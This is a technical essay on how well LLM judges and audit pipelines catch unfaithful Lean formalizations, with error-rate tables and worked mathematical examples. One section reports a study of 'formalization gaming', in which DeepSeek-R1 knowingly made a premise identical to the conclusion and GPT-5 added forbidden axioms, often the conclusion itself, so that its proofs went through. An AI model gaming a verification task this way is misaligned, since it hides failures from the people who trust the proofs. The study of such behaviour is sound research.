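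A larger batch from the first version of the paper, with 91 compiling outputs from Aristotle that had a majority label, shows the same pattern. The rule accepted 5 of the 22 unfaithful outputs (23%) and rejected 5 of the 69 faithful ones (7%). The revision dropped about two fifths of that batch, so these counts include statements that Zhang and colleagues no longer use. In the first version, they noted that the two kinds of error were equally numerous and concluded that the rule didn't inflate the measured share of faithful outputs. This is correct for that batch, but the errors cancel despite their different rates only because Aristotle wrote about three times as many faithful outputs as unfaithful ones.

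The condition for the errors to cancel is em = (1 − e)f, which means

e = f/(m + f).

With the rates from the 53 outputs, this is 16%. Aristotle's unfaithful share was 11%, so the rule accepted slightly fewer outputs than the reviewers did. If the unfaithful share rose to 30% and the rates stayed the same, the rule would accept about 76% of the outputs, although only 70% would be faithful.

Combining two audits gives estimates of both rates for the agent built on GPT-5.2. Reviewer 1 found 3 of 70 acceptances unfaithful, which scales up to about 5.6 of all 131. The blinded panel found 54 of the 67 rejections unfaithful and 13 faithful. So m is about 5.6/59.6 and f is about 13/138.4, both 9%. The precision of acceptances is 95.7% for both the agent and Aristotle, yet the estimates of m are 9% and 33%, because the agent made many more errors that the judges caught.

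Given sampling error in Reviewer 1's audit alone, the agent's m could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%, and any errors that Reviewer 1 missed would make the true value higher. Neither audit establishes whether the two-judge rule errs toward acceptance or rejection. However, they do show that a judge with 96% precision on acceptances could miss as few as one in ten unfaithful formalizations or as many as one in three.

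### How Fyan's audit reaches a verdict

There is more data on the effect of the criterion, because Zhao and colleagues scored the same verdicts against two sets of labels. They were testing the audit in Fyan, a system that formalizes whole documents theorem by theorem. Later theorems import earlier ones, so Zhao and colleagues consider a false acceptance much worse than a false rejection. A false rejection leads to another round of translation. After a false acceptance, the system freezes the wrong statement, proves it and builds on it, and no later step checks it again.

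This is a good reason to care more about m, but a false rejection is somewhat more harmful than they suggest. When the judge rejects a faithful statement, it goes back to the translator, and the judge may then accept an unfaithful replacement.

The audit works in four steps.

1. A language model breaks the source text into a logical tree before it sees any Lean. It attaches literal quotations from the source to the tree, and a second call to the model reviews the result.
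2. A program reads the Lean statement after Lean has filled in everything the code leaves implicit, along with the definitions the statement uses. It cuts both trees into *slots*, which hold objects, hypotheses, claims and definitions.
3. The model pairs the slots of the source with those of the Lean statement and records how each pair is related.
4. A program checks the record and computes a grade.

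This design makes a missing hypothesis hard to overlook. If the source assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement includes only x > 0, the slot for x < 1 has no match, and the program scores it as an omission. Restrictions inside Lean types also get slots.

Each pair gets a grade from 0 to 3.

| Relation between the paired slots | Grade |
|---|---|
| Same content and structure | 3 |
| Equivalent at once, after a change of notation or a checked definition | 2 |
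| A real change, with a short argument that the two are equivalent or that one implies the other in the permitted direction | 1 |
| A mismatch, or a comparison the model couldn't resolve | 0 |

A conclusion may become stronger and a hypothesis weaker. The program determines the permitted direction for each slot from the statement's logical structure, since each negation and each "if" reverses it. The whole statement gets the lowest grade of any pair and passes if that grade is a 2 or a 3.

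A grade of 1 normally sends the statement back for repair. Fyan can also run with a passing grade of 1, but then somebody or something must prove in Lean that the accepted statement implies a version closer to the source. Suppose that the source claims G₀(x) for every x satisfying A₀(x), and the accepted statement claims G₁(y) for every y satisfying A₁(y). The proof needs a map t from the source's objects to the other statement's objects, and two implications:

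A₀(x) → A₁(t(x)), and, given A₀(x), G₁(t(x)) → G₀(x).

For example, the theorem that n · m is even for every even n and every integer m implies that n² is even for every even n. The map t sends n to the pair (n, n). The hypothesis carries over unchanged, and "n · n is even" gives "n² is even". The proof covers only the two formal statements, so an auditor still has to judge whether the second one matches the text.

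A program computes the verdict from what the model records. If the model records a change of meaning as only a change of notation, the statement gets a 2 and passes.

### The same verdicts under two criteria

Zhao and colleagues compared the audit with a *direct judge*, which reads the source and the Lean statement and answers in one call. Both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at low reasoning effort. They were tested on 300 statements from ConsistencyCheck. Experts had labelled half of these consistent with their texts and half inconsistent.

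Zhao and colleagues then checked all 300 labels against their strict criterion, under which a formalization must restate its text. Claude Opus 5.5 first sorted the statements without seeing the old labels or either method's verdicts, and the researchers confirmed every class themselves. They changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way.

| Method | Labels | Unfaithful accepted (m) | Faithful rejected (f) | Accuracy |
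|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | original | 27 of 150 (18%) | 8 of 150 (5%) | 88% |
| Fyan's audit | original | 19 of 150 (13%) | 39 of 150 (26%) | 81% |
| Direct judge | stricter | 75 of 206 (36%) | 0 of 94 (0%) | 75% |
| Fyan's audit | stricter | 46 of 206 (22%) | 10 of 94 (11%) | 81% |

The upper and lower halves of the table come from the same runs, so the direct judge accepted 169 statements and rejected 131 in both. It had accepted 48 of the 56 relabelled statements, and these became misses. It had rejected the other eight, which were the only statements previously counted as false alarms.

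The direct judge errs toward acceptance under both sets of labels, and much more so under the stricter set. Fyan's audit errs toward rejection under the original labels, where it rejects a quarter of the faithful statements and accepts an eighth of the unfaithful ones, but toward acceptance under the stricter labels.

The comparison between the two methods also reverses. Under the original labels, the direct judge was right and the audit wrong on 45 statements, and the opposite happened on 22. Under the new labels, those counts are 24 and 43. However, Fyan's audit encodes the stricter criterion in its list of permitted conversions and its passing grade. The people who built the audit chose that criterion and confirmed the labels, and they describe only the model's screening as blind. The result is good evidence that the audit applies its own standard better than a single prompt does, but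 it doesn't show that the audit is more accurate by the standard of someone who accepts any provably equivalent formalization.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the direct judge's prompt also set the stricter criterion, since it required the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, with nothing added, dropped, weakened or strengthened. This is fair for some of the 56 statements, such as the square-root exercise, where the finite-dimension hypothesis is plainly an addition. But 36 of the 56 can be proved equivalent to their texts, and requiring "the same hypotheses" doesn't settle whether two hypotheses count as the same when showing they are equivalent takes a few lines of algebra.

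Only 8 of the 56 are not equivalent to their texts at all, and the remaining 12 depend on a reading or an assumption that the text does not state. If only those 8 labels had changed, the direct judge would have missed between 27 and 35 of 158 unfaithful statements, depending on how many of the 8 it had accepted. Its m would then be 17 to 22%, close to the original figure. Most of the rise to 36% therefore comes from the change of criterion rather than from mistakes in the old labels.

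Part of the audit's tendency to reject comes from a rule about failed runs. In 10 of the 300 cases, the model failed three times in a row to produce a record that the program would accept, and the audit counted these as rejections. Seven of these were statements the experts had called inconsistent. If the audit had accepted all ten, it would have missed 26 of the 150 inconsistent statements under the original labels, compared with 27 for the direct judge. The failed runs therefore account for almost all of the audit's apparent advantage in catching errors on those labels. The audit also costs about twenty times as much per statement, an estimated 0.15 yuan compared with 0.007.

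### Better translators leave fewer errors to catch

A judge can also appear to change direction because the translation system has improved. Of all compiling formalizations, the judge correctly rejects the share e(1 − m) and wrongly rejects the share (1 − e)f. The ratio of correct rejections to wrong ones is therefore

[e/(1 − e)] × [(1 − m)/f].

The second factor depends only on the judge and equals 9 when m = f = 10%. The first factor depends on the translation system and falls from 3/7 when e is 30% to 1/99 when e is 1%.

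| Unfaithful share (e) | Share the judge rejects | Rejections that are correct | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 99% |
| 3% | 12% | 22% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 99.9% |

The judge in this table is as likely to err on a faithful formalization as on an unfaithful one, but someone who audited only its rejections at e = 1% might call it far too strict. As translation systems improve, the share that the judge rejects (second column) stops falling at about f, so a benchmark scored by this judge would show a perfect translator failing on 10% of its compiling output.

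Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the only judge of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 25 of Astra's compiling outputs and 29 of Opus's. If those rejections were all correct, the gap between the compilation rate and the faithfulness rate would be 11.0 percentage points for Astra and 12.8 for Opus, compared with 28.2 for the older agent built on GPT-5.2 by the same measure. But a review classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus.

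The paper reports similar counts of GPT-5.2's rejections for the other systems. The last column gives the unfaithful share, which is estimated from human audits for the agent and Aristotle. For the rest, the share includes only errors found among the rejections, so it is a lower bound.

| Translation system | Labels from | Rejections that were real errors | Unfaithful share (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
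| Goedel-Prover | models | 31 of 32 (97%) | at least 66% |
| Kimina autoformalizer | models | 44 of 46 (96%) | at least 60% |
| Kimina-Prover | models | 14 of 14 (100%) | at least 58% |
| Herald | models | 23 of 26 (88%) | at least 47% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | people | 53 of 64 (83%) | about 30% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | models | 11 of 14 (79%) | at least 25% |
| Aristotle | people | 4 of 5 (80%) | about 11% |
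| GPT-5.2 without tools | models | 5 of 7 (71%) | at least 9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro without tools | models | 1 of 3 (33%) | at least 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | models | 3 of 29 (10%) | at least 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | models | 1 of 25 (4%) | at least 0.5% |

The two right-hand columns aren't independent, since the same errors enter both, but the pattern is what the formula predicts for a judge whose own error rates change little. GPT-5.2's f is an estimated 7.9% for the agent. For each of the two newest models, it is at least 7.8% counting only the judge's clear mistakes, and 11 to 12% if rejections of formalizations of defective textbook statements are included. With the agent's error rates and an e of 1%, the formula predicts that about 10% of the rejections would be correct, while the review found that 7% were.

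### How far to trust the review of the newer models

Language models, not people, labelled the 54 rejections. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them first, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed them with access to the first review. A further round settled the six cases where the two disagreed about a translation error. In 29 of the 54 cases, Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own translation. Where GPT-5.2 had accepted the other model's translation of the same statement, the first reviewer also saw that translation, which may have made the rejected one look better.

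Zhang and colleagues tested a nearly identical procedure on the 69 rejected formalizations that already had human labels. Its verdict matched the reviewers' majority on 55. It accepted 10 of the 57 that the majority had called unfaithful, so it errs somewhat toward acceptance. If it missed the same share of errors in the newer models' rejections, those would contain about five errors instead of four. Counting every formalization that either reviewing model flagged gives 8 of 54, or 15%. On the human-labelled set, this looser count missed only 3 of the 57 errors. With either adjustment, the conclusion that most of the 54 rejections were wrong still holds.

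Lean proofs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewing models. In ten cases GPT-5.2 had rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other. Lean proves the two statements equivalent for nine of these pairs, and one pair is identical character for character, with grades of 10 and 2. Equivalent translations could both be unfaithful, but opposite verdicts on them are hard to defend. Lean also proves four other rejected translations equivalent to translations of the same statements that human reviewers had accepted.

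Some of GPT-5.2's stated reasons are also false. One exercise is to show that the permutations (1 2) and (1 2 3) generate the group S₃. Astra wrote (1 2 3) as a product of two swaps, and GPT-5.2 gave the translation an 8 because the product was supposedly the inverse of (1 2 3). A check in Lean confirms that the product is (1 2 3). Even if the objection were correct, it would hardly matter, since a permutation and its inverse generate the same group.

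Some of the rejections also stem from defects in the textbook statements. Of the 50 rejections that the review didn't class as translation errors, it attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to a defective statement and 7 to both. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on statements that are false as printed. In three cases it gave Astra's literal translation a 10 and rejected Opus's version, which added the missing hypothesis. In a fourth it did the opposite. When all 18 statements flagged as defective are excluded, the review found real errors in 1 of 15 rejected translations from Astra and 3 of 20 from Opus. For the older agent, human reviewers confirmed 45 of 55 rejections. Defective statements therefore account for only a small part of the drop in precision.

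The newer models' accepted translations got no comparable review, so m is unknown for them. GPT-5.2 could be missing a large share of their errors, but it caught only 4, so the number it missed is small unless m is very high. To match the 32 clear false rejections, it would have had to accept 32 unfaithful translations, an m of 89%. For these two systems, the judge almost certainly makes more false rejections than false acceptances, even if its false acceptance rate is higher.

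### The passing grade

Lowering the two-judge rule's passing grade from 9 to 7 also loosens the criterion, because the rule then accepts formalizations that are strengthened or weakened in an important way. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of between 24.7 and 37.9 points for the agent when they used passing grades from 7 to 10.

The audits of the agent's output show roughly how changing the passing grade would affect the error rates. Lowering it to 7 would pass 11 of the 67 rejected formalizations, and raising it to 10 would fail another 19. The ranges below cover every way of dividing those formalizations into faithful and unfaithful ones, and assume that Reviewer 1's error share holds for all 131 acceptances.

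| Passing grade | Compiling outputs rejected | m | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 of 198 | 9–28% | 1–9% |
| 9 | 67 of 198 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 86 of 198 | 0–9% | 19–23% |

Requiring a 10 at least doubles f, and it may not lower m at all. In the April review, the three accepted formalizations that the expert failed had each received a 10 from the judges and between 5 and 7 from the expert. Requiring a 10 would not have rejected any of them, because it removes only formalizations that the judges scored below 10, and the judges did not detect these errors.

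Lowering the passing grade looks more promising. When GPT-5.2 regraded the 74 compiling outputs that the two-judge rule had rejected in the human audits, the faithful ones averaged 7.9 and the unfaithful ones 4.9, so many false rejections fell just short of the passing grade. But 58 of the 74 outputs were unfaithful and only 16 were faithful, so accepting even a small fraction of the unfaithful ones would cancel much of the gain.

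Grades also vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the newer models' rejected translations five more times each. Of the 50 that the review had not classed as translation errors, 37 stayed rejected, while 2 of the 4 real errors were accepted in a majority of the new runs. GPT-5.2 also rejected 4 of a sample of 40 translations it had previously accepted. It had accepted more than 370 translations from these two models, so at that rate regrading everything would add more rejections than it removed. Regrading only the rejections would shift the results toward acceptance without any change in the passing grade.

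Fyan's audit shows the effect of a passing grade on a larger set with known labels. Zhao and colleagues report the result for a passing grade of 1 under the original labels, and the other figures can be calculated from their counts.

| Lowest grade accepted | m, original labels | f, original labels | m, stricter labels | f, stricter labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 150 (35%) | 21 of 150 (14%) | 92 of 206 (45%) | 5 of 94 (5%) |
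| 2 | 19 of 150 (13%) | 39 of 150 (26%) | 46 of 206 (22%) | 10 of 94 (11%) |
| 3 | 0 of 150 (0%) | 144 of 150 (96%) | 0 of 206 (0%) | 88 of 94 (94%) |

Under the original labels, the judge errs toward acceptance when the passing grade is 1 and toward rejection when it is 2. Raising the passing grade to 3 is useless in practice, because only 6 of the 300 statements got a 3. The other 124 statements that the audit accepts all got a 2, and they include all 46 unfaithful statements it accepts under the stricter labels. In each of those 46, the model had recorded a difference in meaning as a routine conversion, so catching them would require better judgments about the individual slots.

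## Which misformalizations judges accept

A false acceptance rate doesn't show what was wrong with the formalizations a judge mistakenly accepted. The kind of error matters when choosing a second check, because a program that searches for contradictory hypotheses won't detect a library definition that is slightly too strong.

Most evidence about kinds of error comes from individual cases. In some, the formalization is wrong by any reasonable criterion because it is false although the text is true, it is vacuous, or a proof of it would not prove the text. In others, everyone agrees on what the Lean statement means but not on whether it is close enough to the text. A judge that accepts one of these may only be applying a different criterion from the expert's.

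### Wrong scope

A problem in miniF2F gives the sum of the first five terms of an arithmetic series as 70 and the sum of the first ten as 210. If the first term is a and the common difference is d, the terms are a + kd for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One Lean version of the first condition is

```
∑ k in range 5, a + k * d = 70
```

This looks right, but in Mathlib's notation the sum ends at the plus sign. Lean adds a five times and then adds k · d once, where this k is a separate variable rather than the index of the sum. The two conditions become 5a + kd = 70 and 10a + kd = 210. Subtracting one from the other gives a = 28, but the series in the text starts with 8.4. Putting parentheses around `a + k * d` fixes the statement.

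Experts had labelled this formalization inconsistent with the text, but the direct judge tested by Zhao and colleagues accepted it. Their slot-by-slot audit rejected it and gave an example, a = 28 and kd = −70, that satisfies the Lean hypotheses but not the text. The direct judge may have accepted the formalization because it resembled the expected formula.

Zhao and colleagues used that problem as a development example, outside the 300 statements on which they scored the two methods, but similar errors occurred among the 300. Under the original expert labels, the audit correctly classified 22 statements that the direct judge got wrong. Six of these had structural errors in scope, quantification or intervals, and the direct judge had accepted all six. It accepted 27 unfaithful statements in total, so at least 22% of its false acceptances had structural errors. The judge's acceptance rate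 for structural errors depends on how many of the 150 unfaithful statements had them. The rate would be at least half if 12 did, but could be as low as a tenth if 60 did.

### Conditions that are never or always true

Exercise 3.2.21 in ProofNet concerns two permutations σ and τ that "disturb no common element" and satisfy στ = e, where e is the identity. The task is to show that both are the identity. The first condition means that no element is moved by both, so at least one of the two must fix each element:

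```
∀ a, σ a = a ∨ τ a = a
```

The ProofNet version requires instead that exactly one of them moves each element, which amounts to this:

```
∀ a, σ a = a ↔ τ a ≠ a
```

The theorem is vacuous because no permutations of a nonempty set satisfy both this condition and στ = e. If σ moves a and τ fixes it, στ sends a to σ(a), which is not a. If τ moves a and σ fixes it, τ sends a to some other element b, and σ can't send b to a because it already sends a to itself.

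The experts who labelled ConsistencyCheck accepted this statement. Zhao and colleagues found the contradiction when they rechecked the labels, and the statement is one of eight they reclassified as not equivalent to the text. The published counts don't show whether their direct judge also accepted it, so the case is firm evidence of a human error but only suggestive evidence about the judge.

Judges do catch some conditions that have lost their content. One topology exercise in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues gives two conditions under which an analytic function g on a domain Z has a logarithm. The first is that g is never zero. The second is that g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can be shrunk to a point without crossing zero. The agent wrote the second condition as follows:

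```
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x, ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x),
  Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The second condition requires only that, for every loop γ, *some* loop γ₀ at g(x) shrinks to a point. Since γ₀ need not be the image of γ, the constant loop at g(x) always qualifies. The condition therefore holds for every g, and the theorem implies that every function that is never zero has a logarithm. That is false for g(z) = z on the plane without zero.

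GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both gave this formalization a 4, and the three reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3. The two-judge rule also rejected many cruder misformalizations from the weaker translation systems, including tautologies, difficult concepts defined as `True`, and theorems with contradictory hypotheses.

### Default values

The two judges disagreed about the exercise on matrix groups, which asks for a proof that a nonempty set G of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. In abridged form, the agent's formalization has these two hypotheses and this conclusion:

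```
A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G
A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G
-- conclusion
1 ∈ G
```

The statement is false when G contains only the zero matrix, which is its own inverse in Mathlib. Adding the hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible would make it true.

Gemini and one of the three reviewers gave this formalization a 10, but GPT-5.2 gave it a 6, so the two-judge rule rejected it. The error is hard to see because the Lean code follows the English almost word for word, and a reader has to know what `A⁻¹` means in Lean when the matrix `A` has no inverse.

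Default values also mislead the people who write reference formalizations. FormalTCS, a benchmark of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, includes a statement about the smallest loss that any hypothesis in a class H can achieve. The reference expresses this as a bounded infimum, which in Lean has the general form

```
⨅ h ∈ H, L h
```

Lean evaluates this in two steps. For each h, it takes the infimum of L h over all proofs that h belongs to H, and then it takes the infimum of the results over every h. If h is not in H, no such proofs exist, and Lean sets the infimum of the empty set of real numbers to 0. When losses are nonnegative, a single h outside the class therefore makes the "smallest loss in H" equal 0. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the problem with a check in Lean. The translation system correctly took the infimum over the class itself, but BEq+ could not prove its output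 equivalent to the flawed reference and so did not certify it.

Mathlib's `Nat.card` similarly defaults to 0 for infinite types, the same value it gives for empty ones. One of the agent's formalizations admits an extra case in which `Nat.card` is 0, and a majority of the reviewers accepted it. GPT-5.2 rejected it, though possibly for another reason.

### Library notions that differ from the textbook's

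A name in Mathlib can match a textbook term but have a different definition. Such a mismatch produced the clearest case of an unfaithful formalization that both judges and the human majority accepted.

One of Aristotle's outputs, labelled B-081 in the audit, formalizes an exercise about series. One of its hypotheses is `HasSum b t`, where b is a sequence of real numbers. In the usual textbook definition, a series converges to t if its partial sums, taken in order, approach t. `HasSum` requires the sums over all sufficiently large finite sets of terms to be close to t, whatever the order. For real numbers, this is possible only if the series converges absolutely. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2 under the textbook definition but has no sum under `HasSum`.

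The Lean theorem assumes absolute convergence, but the exercise doesn't, so proving the theorem would prove the exercise for only some of the series it covers. Both judges accepted the theorem. Two of the three reviewers gave it a 10, and Reviewer 2 gave it a 5. Reviewer 2 also agreed with the judges least often overall, so a method that gives more weight to reviewers who agree with the majority would have given less to Reviewer 2, who was right about this theorem.

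The same definition raises a subtler question about an output that everyone accepted. The exercise is to show that rearranging an absolutely convergent series doesn't change its sum. Aristotle's formalization assumes that the absolute values are summable and concludes

```
∑' n, a (σ n) = ∑' n, a n
```

where σ is a permutation of the natural numbers. The judges gave it 9 and 10, and the reviewers gave it 10, 10 and 9. But Mathlib's infinite sum doesn't depend on order by definition, and it is 0 when no such sum exists. The equation therefore holds for every sequence, and the assumption of absolute convergence plays no part in proving it. What the textbook asks the reader to show, that the ordered partial sums of both series have the same limit, is now part of the link between Mathlib's definition and the textbook's. The formalization uses the standard notation, so accepting it is defensible,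 but a proof of it would skip the point of the exercise.

The statement with `HasSum` covers too few objects, whereas the Lean version of an exercise from Herstein's algebra textbook covers too many. The exercise is to prove that every ideal of the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices is either zero or the whole ring. In the textbook, an ideal is closed under multiplication by ring elements on both sides. In Lean, `Ideal` over a noncommutative ring means a left ideal, which only has to be closed under multiplication on the left. The matrices whose second column is zero form a left ideal that is neither zero nor the whole ring, so the Lean statement is false.

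Fyan's audit accepted the formalization about ideals. It had already collected evidence from Mathlib that `Ideal` means a left ideal, but no step required the model to compare this with the textbook's meaning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an audit must require this comparison as well as retrieve the definition.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. They had GPT-5.2 regrade 74 human-labelled formalizations that the two-judge rule had rejected, three times with up to 30 relevant Mathlib definitions in the prompt and three times without. It accepted the same 8 of the 16 faithful formalizations either way. Of the 58 unfaithful ones, it accepted one without the definitions and none with them. However, all 74 had already been rejected, so the result doesn't show whether the definition of `HasSum` would have led the judges to reject B-081.

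GPT-5.2 sometimes did better than the reviewers on errors of this kind. One formalization asks for an isomorphism between a group and the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, but the textbook meant the cyclic group, which uses addition. No group is isomorphic to the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, because 0 has no multiplicative inverse. Most reviewers accepted the formalization, but GPT-5.2 rejected it. GPT-5.2 also rejected a translation by Claude Opus 5.5 that was supposed to count groups of order n up to isomorphism. Lean had compared all the group structures using the same built-in multiplication, so the count was one for every n, although it should be two when n = 4.

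### Assumptions that a textbook leaves out

Textbooks often leave conditions to the surrounding text or to convention, and a formalization that omits them can be false. One of the agent's formalizations omits the condition a ≤ b, and the statement fails when b < a. Textbook readers rarely think about that case because intervals are conventionally written with the smaller endpoint first, but Lean allows either order. A majority of reviewers accepted this formalization, while GPT-5.2 rejected it.

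ProofNet's exercise 1.13a omits the condition that a domain in the complex plane is connected, and Zhao and colleagues found that the resulting statement is false. Theorems of this type need the condition because a function can be constant on each of two separate pieces without being constant overall. The original experts had accepted the statement, but Fyan's audit graded it 1 and sent it back for repair.

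These are errors even if any provably equivalent formalization counts as faithful. As with the theorem about maxima on a compact set, each formalization leaves out something that mathematicians take for granted.

### Disputes about the criterion

The opposite case, in which the formalization *adds* an assumption that the textbook makes elsewhere, is harder to classify. ProofNet's exercise 7.9 is about normal operators on complex inner-product spaces. It claims that such an operator is self-adjoint exactly when it has only real eigenvalues. The Lean version includes the hypothesis

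```
[FiniteDimensional ℂ V]
```

which the source textbook assumes throughout. Without it, the claim can fail, since an operator on an infinite-dimensional space may have no eigenvalues at all. For example, multiplying each square-integrable function on [0, 2π] by e^(it) is a normal operator without eigenvalues. All its eigenvalues are then trivially real, but it isn't self-adjoint.

The experts accepted the version with the added hypothesis, but Zhao and colleagues relabelled it inconsistent, as they did with the similar exercise on square roots. They have a point, because a judge that sees only the exercise can't check what the textbook assumes elsewhere. But their rule favours a literal translation that is false over a version the textbook's author would recognize. Including the textbook's standing assumptions in the judge's input would resolve most disputes of this type.

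GPT-5.2 has favored the literal version in similar cases, including two topology exercises from Zhang and colleagues about how the compactness of a product X × Y relates to that of X and Y. Both exercises are false as printed when one space is empty and the other is not compact, because the product is then empty and therefore compact. GPT-5.2 gave both literal translations a 10 and rejected both versions that add the assumption that the spaces are nonempty. Human reviewers had also accepted a literal translation of one of the exercises. However, *The Faithfulness Gap* labels the repaired version of the theorem about maxima as faithful. By that standard, GPT-5.2 accepted two misformalizations and rejected two faithful translations.

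The dispute about the injective homomorphism x ↦ (x, 1) concerns content supplied by a type. Aristotle's formalization is

```
Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)
```

Both judges gave the Lean statement a 10, and the three reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. A proof of the statement, together with the type of `MonoidHom.inl`, proves everything in the exercise. The audit still counts both acceptances as errors because they disagree with the majority label.

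Other formalizations differ from the text by more than notation but still imply the original statement. Human reviewers accepted a version of an exercise on orthogonal matrices that covers every commutative ring, not just the real numbers. Experts also accepted a Lean version of a 2013 competition problem about ten terms of a sequence. In the problem, the recurrence applies from the third term on, but the Lean sequence is infinite and satisfies the recurrence at every index. The two versions are equivalent because any ten terms that satisfy the recurrence can be extended to such a sequence, but seeing this takes an argument and a change of index.

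The acceptance rate can be estimated more precisely for these disputes than for most real errors. The direct judge rejected only eight of the 56 statements that Zhao and colleagues relabelled. Even if all eight belonged to the same class, the judge must have accepted most of the statements that need an argument to show they are equivalent to the text.

| Why the statement was relabelled | Number | Accepted by the direct judge |
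|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the text, but only by an argument | 36 | 28 to 36 (78–100%) |
| Depends on an unstated reading or assumption | 12 | 4 to 12 (33–100%) |
| Not equivalent to the text | 8 | 0 to 8 (0–100%) |

The published totals give no information about the acceptance rate for the real errors, which are in the last row. The rates also apply only to statements that experts had originally accepted. A random sample of argued equivalences would include some that the experts had rejected, and the judge might reject a larger share of those.

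### Premises changed to make a proof work

In the cases so far, the translator had no obvious reason to prefer the wrong statement, but a model that also has to prove what it writes may have one. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in everyday English, each with a list of premises and a conclusion. The model turns the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. It must make up its own predicates for phrases such as "won the most medals", because Mathlib doesn't define them.

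An error counts as *formalization gaming* if it allows a proof that a faithful formalization would not, whether or not the error was intentional. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge used to classify suspicious outputs, missed at least two clear errors.

In the first, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving one from the other requires a rule that connects the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 instead wrote

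```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

The premise is now identical to the conclusion, so the proof is trivial. The model wrote in its reasoning that this interpretation would make the theorem trivial, but used it anyway. Its answer, "True", matched the answer key, so checking the answer could not expose the problem either.

In the second case, the conclusion concerns "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created. DeepSeek-R1 formalized the relation with the predicate `Adores`, and its reasoning treats the phrase as referring to designs adored by Max. It answered "True" when the right answer was "False". Both errors replace one plausible predicate with another, and nothing in the logical structure looks wrong.

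Kim and colleagues also used the judge to classify 124 wrong answers from runs in which one model wrote the formalization and the proof together. The judge labeled the formalization faithful in 95 of them (77%). The case with `Adores` shows that this count can include unfaithful formalizations. The judge also labeled some faithful formalizations unfaithful, so the true share could be higher or lower than 77%.

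Added premises were easier to identify. In a separate set of runs, the models first wrote a formalization and then had to prove it without changing it. GPT-5 broke this rule 107 times by adding an axiom. Kim and colleagues excluded two cases with faulty source problems, and the judge classified 103 of the other 105 as unfaithful. In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. But these figures don't measure how well the judge finds such axioms, because a program had already found them by comparing the code from the two steps. DeepSeek-R1 usually made its mistakes in the first step, so this comparison could not detect them.

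### Error types and injected errors

To measure m separately for each kind of error, one needs many formalizations with a known error of each kind. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, built a dataset of this type. They reviewed about 2,000 misaligned pairs and sorted the errors into 28 categories, which fall into three groups:

- **Semantic errors** affect the mathematical content, such as a wrong quantifier or connective, a wrong type or operator, or a misunderstood concept.
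- **Constraint errors** affect the conditions under which a statement holds, such as the range of a variable or an index, or a missing premise. This group also has general categories for errors in premises, conclusions and helper definitions that fit nowhere else.
- **Implementation errors** come from Lean's conventions, such as truncated subtraction and division or an unexpected order of operations.

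When an error fits several categories, the more specific one takes priority. The misplaced sum from miniF2F clearly belongs to the last group, and the condition on permutations is a wrong connective. The matrix exercise is harder to classify. Its error comes from a Lean convention, but the implementation group covers only truncation and operator precedence, so the error would probably count as a missing premise. A missing a ≤ b might be put in the same category, although a judge needs to know much less about Mathlib to notice it. A low overall acceptance rate for missing premises could therefore hide a high rate for errors involving default values.

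Wang and colleagues started with 17,825 aligned pairs and had Claude Sonnet 4 introduce errors of specified types. They kept 52,521 altered statements that compiled and whose error type the same model confirmed in a second pass. In a manual check of 200 samples, 98% of the labels were correct. They then tested several models on 7,030 held-out items and on ConsistencyCheck, whose errors people made by accident. The scores are consistent with "misaligned" being the positive class, so m is one minus recall, and f can be estimated from the precision and the share of misaligned items.

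| Judge | m, injected errors | f, injected errors | m, ConsistencyCheck | f, ConsistencyCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 55% | 32% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 19% | 27% | 27% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 45% | 31% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 22% | 51% | 2% |
| FormalRx-8B, trained on injected errors | 16% | 18% | 35% | 28% |

Every judge in the table accepted a larger share of the accidental errors than of the injected ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about half of the accidental errors and only a sixth of the injected ones. All the general-purpose models also accepted more of the *faithful* statements in ConsistencyCheck, so they were more inclined to accept statements there in general. The accidental errors may also be subtler, since they got past the people who wrote and published the benchmarks. Only FormalRx-8B, which Wang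 and colleagues trained, did worse on both faithful and unfaithful statements. A judge's acceptance rate for injected errors is therefore a poor guide to how many accidental errors it will accept.

A judge may also correctly reject a statement without finding the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 84.5% of the injected errors, but its recall in naming the right category, averaged over the categories, was only 33.5%. Some of the difference comes from the priority rules, because a judge can describe an error correctly and still choose the wrong one of two overlapping categories. In other cases, it may have rejected the statement for a reason unrelated to the injected error.

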